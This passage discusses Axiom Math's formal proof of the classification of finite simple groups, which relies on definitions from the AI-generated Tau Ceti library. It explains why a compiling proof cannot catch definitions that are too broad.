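Axiom Math's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem for a finished proof. The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. These definitions cover all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of these groups. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He considered the proof itself by far the strongest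 evidence that the statement was right.

This argument is reasonable for a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every such group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the argument doesn't apply to a definition that is too broad. If a definition also covered groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker than intended, but a proof could still compile, and only someone who read the definition would notice the error.
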